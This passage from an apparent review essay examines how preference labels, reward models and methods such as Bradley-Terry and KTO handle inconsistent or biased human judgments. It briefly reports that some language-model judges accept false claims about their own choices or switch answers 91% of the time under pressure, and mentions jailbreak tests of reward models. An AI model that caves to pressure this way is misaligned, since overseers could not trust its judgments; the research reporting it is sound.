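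The size of the effect is also uncertain. In simulations that drew five annotators at a time, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the researchers used only the less variable half of the annotators, and for 11 when they used only the more variable half. They don't explain how they got from these counts to 18.6%, and they leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model. Age, education, politics and the other traits they examined did little to predict who was inconsistent, so a developer couldn't easily screen for inconsistency.

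### Asking again after three days

A cleaner test is to show people the same two answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised AI answers, did this with ten people after three days, without showing them their earlier choices. The scale ran from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. In 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), people favoured the same answer both times. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had first called it slightly better. Someone picking points on the scale at random would favour the same answer again 40% of the time.

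The standard Bradley-Terry model allows for this many reversals, so the retest doesn't show that the model is wrong. If we ignore ties and suppose people pick the answer they prefer 80% of the time, they will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Reversals would count against the model if they depended on something it leaves out, such as the wording, but this test kept the wording fixed.

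Judgments averaged over many people can be stable even when individual judgments aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a collection of human judgments about advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the preferences in each. The reliability was about 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Everyone used the same interface, though, so a framing effect that influenced all of them would have appeared in both halves.

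### Swapped choices

Annotators may also lose track of what they chose. In what psychologists call choice blindness, people fail to notice that someone has swapped the option they picked for the one they rejected. In the original experiment, published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the experiment to AI training. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of these choices, they saw the chosen answer by itself on a new page and were asked to explain why they chose it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

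People challenged 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had picked an answer tracing Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, in which Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

That participant was not typical. Wu sorted the reasons people gave by which answer they fitted:

| What the person wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
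|---|---|
| Said that this was not the answer she had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer she had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

People clearly defended a choice they hadn't made in only about a fifth of cases. In about a third, something of the original choice seems to have stayed with them. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Some may have noticed at the time and assumed that the website had made a mistake. (Wu used language models to sort the reasons, and they counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said so.)

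The experiment doesn't measure whether preferences are stable, because everyone chose before the swap and Wu never asked them to choose between the same two answers again. The 91% figure also isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong, since in ordinary annotation there is no swap and the dataset records the first choice.

It is better evidence against relying on annotators to spot errors in the record of their own choices, or treating a sensible written reason as proof that a label is right. The mug owner's assistant has the same difficulty. If it recorded her $7 as $5 and read the figure back to her, she might well agree and explain why $5 is fair. She might even come to believe it, since earlier experiments that Wu cites found that swaps changed people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions.

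### What reward models do with wrong labels

Wu also tested whether a developer would notice if many labels were wrong, by training two small reward models on about 160,000 comparisons with a random share of the labels reversed. The smaller model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved with about 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger.

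An example shows why accuracy holds up. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. If a developer reverses 30% of the labels at random, 62% of the labels still favour A, so the model still ranks A first. But the difference in scores that best fits the labels (with β = 1) falls from 1.39 to 0.49.

Accuracy is therefore a poor warning sign, although random errors may matter little to a developer who only needs the right ranking. Errors concentrated in close pairs did more harm. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. In the three-day retest, people were least consistent about slight preferences, so real reversals may be concentrated where they do the most damage. Wu didn't test this directly, because the labels were reversed by a computer, not by people changing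 their minds. The larger model also tolerated more errors than the smaller one, and commercial reward models are usually larger still.

### Whether AI judges escape the problem

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers. Wu gave fifteen such models a version of the swap test. Each model picked an answer and explained its choice, and Wu then calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

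This looks much better than the human result, but the models, unlike the people, could reread their earlier replies. When Wu had the models first give only a label, without reasons, four of them accepted significantly more false statements. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly every false statement.

Pressure changed the models' choices far more often than misinformation did. In another condition, Wu correctly told the models what they had chosen, but added that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. The median model switched 91% of the time. Developers can avoid this by asking a neutral question once, but an AI judge that takes part in a conversation is easily swayed.

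A judge with stable preferences would still be of little use if they didn't match the user's. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model with access to users' personal details predicted their clear preferences correctly only 59.6% of the time. A model trained on such judgments reached 72.8%. People repeated their own strong preferences about 74% of the time, so there may not be much more for a model to learn. The comparison is rough, because only ten people took the retest and it let them answer "about the same".

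### Prices given by language models

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked language models for buying and selling prices for the same objects. They mainly tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. Its selling prices were lower than its buying prices, the reverse of what people usually do. Other small models, including Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, showed the same pattern, which held when the researchers changed how they set up the task. Tak and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training models to be helpful may lead them to name prices that seem fair to the other side.

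A model that would sell a mug for $3 and pay $7 for it reverses the usual human gap between selling and buying prices, but like the mug's owner, it has no single value for the mug. If a developer used the model to stand in for the owner, it would get both of her prices wrong.

Nobody appears to have repeated this price test on the larger models released since, but several studies have examined related behaviour. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3 Flash, how it would feel to win or lose sums of up to £12. Eight of the nine rated gains more intensely than equal losses. When the models chose between gambles and sure amounts, their estimated λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and most showed little loss aversion.

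The ratings also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When two of the models rated each sum separately, they rated small sums not far below large ones. When they rated all the sums in one list, their ratings were almost proportional to the amounts. People also judged ice cream and dinnerware differently when they saw the options side by side.

Buying prices are unstable too. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had three models choose hotel rooms for a user and inferred from the choices how much each model would pay for features such as a harbour view. These amounts rose when the researchers gave the models examples of the user's expensive past choices, which is reasonable because those choices are evidence of what the user likes. But the amounts also changed when the researchers paraphrased the question or listed the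 rooms in a different order. One of the three models was Gemini 3.1 Pro, so this isn't only a weakness of older systems.

Language models can also imitate people's preference for the status quo when prompted. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 reproduced this preference when playing experimental participants. When explicitly told to be biased, they showed a strong bias even in a decision where people had shown none. AI judges seem to forget less than human annotators, at least while they can reread what they wrote, but their valuations, like people's, depend on the question.

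### The missing test of ownership

Most of this evidence concerns wording, repetition and swaps. The endowment effect is about owning something, and no published study seems to have randomly given annotators ownership of an answer to see whether they then preferred it.

In the closest experiments, annotators start from a suggested answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in quotations from community discussions, a task with no single right answer. Only some participants saw labels suggested by a language model, and they tended to adopt them, enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to grade language models, the models' scores went up.

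A starting answer clearly matters, but reluctance to give it up may not be the reason. The annotators rated the suggestions as fairly helpful, so they may have treated them as advice. They may also have accepted them to save effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. People accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct each error they flagged. That task had right answers, so the result is evidence that people avoid work, but only weak evidence about their preferences.

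For AI systems, the closest test comes from *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026), which gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a record of earlier work on a research question. Describing the same work as the model's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference to whether the model tried a new approach. But the models were looking for facts and had nothing to give up.

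A direct test could copy Knetsch's swap experiment, with two AI answers in place of the mug and the chocolate. Each annotator would receive one answer as her own to use, and could then exchange it for the other.

Until someone runs such a test, the link from endowment experiments to annotation is an inference, and there is good reason to doubt it for the most common kind of labelling. An annotator who compares two answers on a screen owns neither and will keep neither. She is in much the same position as the choosers in the mug experiments, who had no mug to lose and valued it at about half the sellers' price. The inference is more plausible when a person decides whether to let an AI replace a paragraph she wrote herself. It is strongest for an assistant that learns from what its user buys and sells, because the user owns the goods she sells.

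## Why more data does not reveal the underlying preference

Collecting more labels helps when their errors are random, because those errors cancel out. It doesn't help when the labels depend on a frame that nobody recorded. Suppose a developer asks many people to choose between a mug and $5. People who own the mug choose it 90% of the time, and people who don't own it choose it 20% of the time. The developer pools the labels and fits a Bradley-Terry model.

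| Labels from owners | Labels choosing the mug | Mug's score minus the $5's score (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | +1.15 |
| 50% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 20% | 34% | −0.66 |

The mug scores slightly higher if half the labels come from owners, and the $5 scores higher if only a fifth do. The order changes when the owners' share falls below three sevenths (about 43%). Each group behaves the same way in every row, so the learned ranking depends on what share of the labels the developer happened to collect from owners.

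More labels would only make the developer more confident. With 100 labels, half of them from owners, the 55% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so she couldn't be sure which option scores higher. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is half a point, and she could be confident that the mug scores higher. But if only a fifth of those labels had come from owners, she would have been equally confident that the $5 scores higher.

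An assistant's log has the same problem. It contains mostly selling decisions when the user is clearing out her kitchen and mostly buying decisions when she is furnishing a new one. The assistant would learn a higher value for the mug in the first case, even though nothing about her had changed.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity, the day, her instructions or a bias. In the mug example, the hidden context is whether the person owns the mug.

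They proved that, with unlimited labels and pairs of options drawn at random, a Bradley-Terry model trained on such data ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for each rival a voter ranks lower.

Under this rule, whether the mug ranks above $5 can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose 60% of labels come from owners, who never sell the mug for less than $7, and the rest come from buyers, who never pay more than $3 for it. Everyone prefers more money to less. The mug then beats $5 in 60% of comparisons.

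If the other options are $4 and $4.50, the mug wins 60% of its comparisons overall and the $5 wins 80%, because the $5 always beats the smaller sums. The model therefore ranks the $5 above the mug, although most labels favour the mug when the two are compared directly. If the other options are $6 and $6.50 instead, the $5 wins only 13% of its comparisons and the mug still wins 60%, so the model ranks the mug above the $5.

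Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) explain why the choice of comparisons matters so much in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The Bradley-Terry model can fit a set of preferences exactly only if each option can be given a single score such that the odds between any two options equal the ratio of their scores. The mug data don't meet this condition. The mug beats $4 and $5 at the same odds, so the two sums should have equal scores, yet everybody prefers $5 to $4.

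When no set of scores fits the preferences, training finds the closest match, and Pukdee and colleagues prove that this match weights each pair of options by how often it appears in the data. Two developers will therefore get different scores from the same people if one asks mostly about small sums and the other mostly about large sums. If the preferences do fit the model, the weights don't affect the scores.

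But a good fit does not guarantee that the data reflect a single preference. The pool at the start of this section had only two options, and a difference between two scores can match any percentage, so the model fits that pool perfectly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value of each option across frames from comparisons, even with an unlimited number of them, because comparisons measure how many people prefer an option but not how much each of them cares. They also show that the learned order of the options does match the order of their averages if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option, independently. Ownership doesn't meet this condition, because it raises the value of the mug but not of the $5.

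"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The poorer students need the information badly. Averaged across all users, the information is valuable, but a model trained on everyone's comparisons would learn to leave it out.

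Hidden context also affects real labels. In a public Anthropic dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, but the data given to the reward model doesn't record which criterion they used. Researchers tested reward models trained on these labels with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an AI into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds of label.

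They then trained models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness labels and 77% with the harmlessness labels, but only 53% with the two combined. A developer can therefore detect that something is missing from her data, but she needs other evidence to find out what it is.

### Two prices and three explanations

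Even if the assistant records the frame and keeps the user's $7 price as an owner separate from her $3 price as a buyer, the two prices don't establish what the mug is worth to her. At least three accounts fit both prices exactly.

| Account | Value of gaining the mug | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Giving up goods or money feels like a loss | About $4.58 | λ is about 1.53 for both |
| Only giving up goods feels like a loss | $3 | λ is about 2.33 for goods |
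| She has no exact value for the mug | A range from $3 to $7 | None needed |

The accounts differ on what the assistant should do when a shop offers the mug for $4. Suppose it sets her loss aversion aside (whether it should is a separate question). The assistant would then buy the mug if it is worth $4.58 to her, but not if it is worth $3. If she has only a range of values for the mug, her prices don't determine whether the assistant should buy it.

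Asking for the same two prices again can't help, because every account already predicts them. There are also many more accounts than these. If V is the mug's value and she may have one λ for mugs and another for money, then

λ for mugs = 7/V

λ for money = V/3

The assistant has two prices but three unknowns, V and the two λs, so any V from $3 to $7 fits with both λs at least 1. If V is $7, for example, she has no loss aversion for the mug, and the whole gap between her prices comes from a dislike of spending.

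A new kind of question would supply a third equation. The assistant could offer her a choice between a mug and cash when she has neither, as experimenters did with choosers. If she dislikes losing goods and money equally, she should switch to the cash at about $4.58. If she minds losing goods but not money, she should switch at $3. The mug experiments with choosers gave mixed results on this, and an average over students couldn't show which is true of her.

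This question doesn't distinguish an exact value of $3 from a range, because a cautious chooser would also switch at $3, the low end of her range.

A small bonus might help distinguish whether she has an exact value for the mug or can't compare it with the money. The assistant could look for a sum at which she says she could go either way, then add a quarter. She should now take the cash if she has an exact value, but will probably remain unsure if she can't compare the two. Another test is to let her use a mug for a month. This should narrow the range if she was only unsure what it was worth, but it may also change how much she would mind losing it.

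Even a clear answer to the chooser's question would not settle what the mug is worth to her. If she switched at $4, the equations would give a λ of 1.75 for mugs and 1.33 for money. If she switched at $6, they would give 1.17 and 2. With three answers and three unknowns, any switching point in the range fits, so the answers cannot test the model. The calculation also assumes that a chooser's answer is unaffected by framing. Someone who thinks that people appreciate a mug properly only when they own one could take $7 as the true value and treat the other answers as underestimates, and the three answers could not refute that view.

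### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from biases

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour. All her biases belong to the planner. The paper then supposes that an AI system already knows her policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so observing her behaviour further could teach it nothing.

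For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the policy. Since such a planner exists for every reward function, a person's behaviour doesn't rule out any goal.

This could be costly. They cite an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the AI system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. (Regret is the value lost by not acting in the best way.)

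Scientists face a similar difficulty, since endless theories fit any set of observations, and they deal with it partly by preferring simple theories. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that simplicity doesn't help here. They measured it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. These absurd explanations of a person turn out to be among the simplest:

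- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces her behaviour.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants to avoid everything she does, and she always picks the worst option.

If the mug's owner wants to do exactly what she does, she wants to refuse $5 for the mug when she has it and to keep her $5 rather than buy the mug when she doesn't. She has no bias, but she also has no single value for the mug that an assistant could use in a new situation.

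Any explanation that reproduces her behaviour must contain a program for that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. The absurd explanations add only a line or two to that program, so they are close to the shortest possible. This argument works in any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann reached much the same conclusion for measures of simplicity that count a program's running time.

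They still had to show that a sensible explanation is longer, and they offered arguments for this instead of a proof. One argument is that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias, including how much more random numbers seem to affect the price of chocolate than the price of wine. This is not very convincing, because those irregularities are part of her behaviour, and any program that reproduces her behaviour has to include them. If a person's brain contains goals and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program might well include both.

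The other main argument, which is better, is that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and the same person may change her mind after hearing a case for the other side. This disagreement would be harder to explain if behaviour itself showed which choices reflect a goal and which reflect a bias.

One part of the result doesn't depend on that dispute. If we take any sensible explanation and reverse both her goals and the planner, so that the planner pursues the opposite of whatever she wants, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a woman who likes mugs from one who hates them and always acts against her own wishes.

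We can exclude that possibility by assuming only that people don't systematically work against their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and think people must share many of them, since we often agree about what other people want. The theorem therefore doesn't make learning preferences hopeless. But the assistant needs a more specific assumption to choose between values of $3 and $4.58 for the mug, because both come from sensible and simple accounts.

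Evidence about how a person decides, as well as what she decides, might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confident manner, that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. An observer who could follow Alice's reasoning might be able to tell which explanation is right, but would have to assume that they had correctly identified which part of her thinking is about the cards and which is about Bob.

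### Assuming the bias

The most direct reply is to assume a particular model of human error and use it to work backwards from choices to preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate rewards too much weight. In its model, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, someone takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, since the $110 counts as only $55. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but will switch to the $100 when the 30 days are up.

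The model was applied to simulated people looking for somewhere to eat. A naive diner sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated diner foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A computer program used the diners' routes to calculate the probability of many different combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error.

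In one test, the diner chose doughnuts on two of three trips. The program put a 59% probability on her preferring the café, because her detour on the other trip looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. A program that did not account for hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as an error.

Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this only weakly supports the program's answer. In another experiment, 120 people who already had evidence that the diner liked the café rated temptation as the best explanation for her stop at the doughnut shop. The model seems to capture how people ordinarily explain such behaviour, but their agreement doesn't prove that they are right about what the diner wants.

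This approach works only if the true bias is among those built into the program. Evans and colleagues left out loss aversion, so their program would have to attribute the mug owner's two prices to something else. A developer could add loss aversion, with λ applying to goods and not to money. The program would then infer that the mug is worth $3, but that answer would be precise only because of the developer's assumption about λ.

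### Learning the bias from many tasks

A developer can try to learn a person's bias instead of assuming one in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate a person's planner across many tasks. They had to assume that she plans the same way in similar tasks. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they also had to assume either that she is close to rational or that the developer already knows what she wants in some of the tasks.

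The researchers tested this on simulated people moving around small grids, where some squares gave rewards and others penalties. These people were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, prone to temptation or fully rational, with and without random errors. The researchers inferred the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations and measured how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

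On average, the methods that learned the bias collected about 85% to 90% of the reward, compared with 80% when assuming that people were rational apart from random errors and 67% when assuming perfect rationality. However, using a neural network as the planner reduced performance when the demonstrator was fully rational. In that case, the learned planners recovered about 87% of the reward, while an exact planner recovered 98%.

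When the researchers dropped the assumption that people are close to rational and trained the network from scratch, it collected almost none of the available reward. Yet one such network predicted 72% of fully rational demonstrators' moves on new grids, compared with about 64% for the same method with the assumption. As the theorem allows, the network was better at predicting behavior but nearly useless for working out what the demonstrators wanted.

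The assumption that people plan alike across tasks creates a serious problem in the mug case. To learn the owner's bias, the assistant would need to observe her trading goods whose value to her is already known. Tokens that she can exchange for a fixed amount of cash are ideal, but people show no endowment effect for such tokens. The assistant would conclude that she has no bias and assume the same for mugs. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

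### When imperfect choices are more informative

Biases can make preferences easier to learn. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver merging into traffic. A rational driver merges the same way whether or not she likes to go fast, so watching her doesn't reveal whether she does. A driver who plans short-sightedly starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't, so an observer who knows how she plans can work out her preference.

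Random errors can be informative too, since the Bradley-Terry model relies on them to estimate how far apart two options are.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of imperfect decision-maker in small random environments and assumed that the observer knew exactly how each one decided. Seven of the eight were more informative than a rational one at some strength of the bias. The exception was the one based on prospect theory, so the finding doesn't extend to loss aversion, at least in those environments.

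The choice of situations also affects what an observer can learn. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) consider a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests always gave a certain diagnosis, every doctor would make the same decisions, and observing more decisions would not reveal how the doctor weighs a needless treatment against a missed heart attack. When the diagnosis is uncertain, she treats patients whose probability of a heart attack is above some threshold, and that threshold reveals the trade-off.

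Similarly, an assistant learns little about a mug from offers of a penny or $100. Offers around $3 and $7 are much more useful, but they locate only the owner's two prices. Laidlaw and Russell also show that an observer can sometimes recover the exact trade-off from a doctor who decides badly, for example because she ignores some of the test results. To do this, the observer needs to know what kinds of rule she might be using and assume that she applies the best rule of that kind.

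*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone find out what she likes by trial and error. If he knows only that her average regret shrinks towards zero, he can eventually identify her best option by copying her latest choice. But the paper proves that no method can guarantee to recover how much better that option is than the others.

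The observer can learn more if he assumes that her choices settle into a pattern of random error like the one in the Bradley-Terry model, because how often she picks each option then reveals the differences in value. Both versions also require her to have a fixed reward function to discover, much as Plott's discovered preference hypothesis does. If experience with mugs creates a preference she didn't have before, the observer will learn the new preference and mistake it for the one she started with.

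### The cost of a wrong assumption

All these methods need a model of how people choose, and some wrong models do much more damage than others. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely error-prone could be worse than ignoring her behaviour and keeping one's prior beliefs. Assuming the right type of bias was often better than ignoring her behaviour, even when the assumed strength was wrong.

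Similarly, suppose the mug's true value to its owner is $3 and only giving up goods feels like a loss to her. An assistant that correctly assumes this bias but uses the average λ of 1.955 will overestimate the value by only 58 cents. One that assumes she minds losing money as much as giving up goods will overestimate it by $1.58, and would overpay for the mug at $4.

Mistakes about what a person could have chosen can be even worse. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who picks a product in flashy packaging because she was effectively unable to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this will conclude that she values the packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot believes she gave the worst possible feedback for her true goals and moves towards the opposite of what she wants.

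*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a nearly correct model of human behaviour can still lead an observer to infer the wrong reward function. For any set of observed actions, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan could construct a person whose behaviour was almost identical to the model's predictions but whose true reward function was very far from the inferred one. The construction is contrived, because the person differs from the model at exactly the actions the observer sees.

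They also proved a more reassuring result. Suppose that the probability of each action changes smoothly with the person's goals and that, roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a reward rises doesn't become attractive again as the reward rises further. Then the average error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so improving the model tightens the limit on how wrong the inferred reward can be. In simulations, and in a test with people steering a spacecraft in a video game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

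This is a good reason to keep improving models of human choice, although *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody will ever realistically eliminate ambiguity and modelling errors, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The guarantee is hard to use for the mug. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a single reward function if the model were correct. They also measure the model's error by comparing its predictions with the person's behaviour at her true reward function, which is what the assistant is trying to find. The assistant can only check whether a model reproduces her $7 and her $3, and the model that values the mug at $3 does so just as well as the one that values it at $4.58.

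## Training methods that model reference points or bias

Developers have to make assumptions about how people choose, but they can pick better ones than those in the Bradley-Terry model. Several training methods now include a reference point or try to discount biased labels. Such a method might copy a human bias into the AI system, use it to learn more from the same labels, or remove it. For the mug owner's assistant, it also matters whose reference point the method uses, because hers depends on what she owns and expects.

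### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains a language model on single answers that people have marked as good or bad, without needing pairs of answers or a separate reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method from prospect theory's value function.

KTO compares the new model with a frozen copy of the old one. For each answer, let

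r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the old model)

If training has made the answer more likely, r is positive. KTO then compares r with a baseline, z0, which serves as the reference point:

loss for a good answer = λ_D × [1 − S(b(r − z0))]

loss for a bad answer = λ_U × [1 − S(b(z0 − r))]

Here S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad answers count, and b sets how quickly the curve levels off. (Ethayarajh and colleagues write b as β, but it isn't the rationality parameter.)

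The baseline z0 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which is the average of r over the answers the new model would write. It starts at zero and grows as the new model drifts from the old one.

Suppose the new model is 20 times as likely as the old one to give a particular answer, so r is about 3. Let z0 = 1, b = 0.5 and both weights equal 1. If people marked the answer as good, its loss is 1 − S(1), or 0.27. If they marked it as bad, its loss is 0.73, and training will push its probability back down.

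If the model drifts further, so that z0 is also 3, the good answer's loss rises to 0.50, although the answer is as likely as before. Ethayarajh and colleagues' intuition is that a model can't make progress by crudely changing everything it writes, so it has to learn what specifically makes an answer good.

Because the curve levels off, KTO also learns little from answers far from the baseline. With b = 0.5, an answer labelled good whose r is 10 below z0 has less than 3% of the maximum influence on training. This helps if the label is wrong, but it hurts if the answer is good and hard to learn.

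### A reference point inside the model

Calculating z0 exactly would be slow because the new model would have to write many answers during training. KTO instead estimates it by matching each answer in a small batch with the wrong prompt and averaging r over the mismatched pairs. It uses this average, or zero if the average is negative, as the baseline for every answer in the batch.

The calculation of z0 doesn't depend on the person who gave the label. Suppose two users get the same rough draft of a letter. One expected a finished letter and marks the draft as bad, while the other expected a refusal and marks it as good. Their reference points differ, but KTO uses the same z0 for both labels. Similarly, z0 doesn't change when a woman's reference point shifts because she has acquired a mug.

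Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two answers and the weights are equal, a KTO update makes the majority's choice relatively more likely. The update does not remove bias from the data, so the result depends on which frame is more common. In the earlier example of people choosing between a mug and $5, KTO would push a model towards the mug if most labels came from owners and towards the $5 if only a fifth did.

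Another of their theorems shows why comparisons alone can't reveal a reference point. Someone who picks the better of two answers might be pleased with both or disappointed by both. Adding the same number to both answers' scores leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged, but it can turn two losses into two gains if the reference point stays fixed.

A thumbs down carries some of this information. But in most of their experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues started from comparisons and treated the chosen answer as good and the rejected one as bad, which they call a naive assumption.

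KTO doesn't include loss aversion by default either, since both weights are 1. When the researchers varied the design, they got these scores on a test of school mathematics (GSM8K) and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

| Version of KTO | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Bad answers count twice as much | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good answers count twice as much | 43.0 | 45.3 |
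| Baseline fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Straight line instead of an S-shaped curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |

Counting bad answers twice as much as good ones comes closest to the average human λ of 1.955, but it did far worse than equal weights, so copying loss aversion doesn't explain the method's success. The method works mainly because the curve levels off, with a smaller benefit from the baseline. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually recommend giving good answers slightly more total weight than bad ones, although they suggest the opposite may work better for tasks such as avoiding toxic text.

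### How well KTO worked

The main alternative in 2024 was direct preference optimization (DPO), which also needs no separate reward model. It trains a language model on pairs of answers using the Bradley-Terry formula. In the experiment reported in the table, DPO scored only 40.0 on GSM8K.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also asked people to compare each model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers, using 214 comparisons per method. People preferred the KTO model's answers 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time. The two methods did about equally well on the Pythia family of models. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples. These results matter in practice because developers can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more cheaply than comparisons.

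KTO has scored higher than DPO on two benchmarks with a newer model. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with each method. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, KTO won 52.3% of comparisons and DPO won 32.9%, after a correction for length. On a set of competition mathematics problems, KTO scored 67.4 and DPO scored 56.7.

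However, prospect theory may not be why KTO works. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO and the clipped loss in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, belong to the same family of "human-aware" losses as KTO. But to qualify, a loss needs little more than some reference point and a value function that never decreases. For DPO, the reference point is the rejected answer. For PPO, they construct a reference point that always equals zero.

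Prospect theory's vocabulary can describe these methods, but that isn't evidence that the reason they work is that annotators think in gains and losses. The value function comes from work on monetary gambles, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say people almost certainly judge text differently.

### Humanline

KTO leaves out prospect theory's other main part, the decision weights that replace probabilities. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) tried to add them in *Humanline*. They give the example of a gamble with a 60% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of winning $100. Someone who gives too much weight to extreme outcomes might treat these chances as 50% and 30%. They suggest that people similarly distort their sense of what a language model is likely to write.

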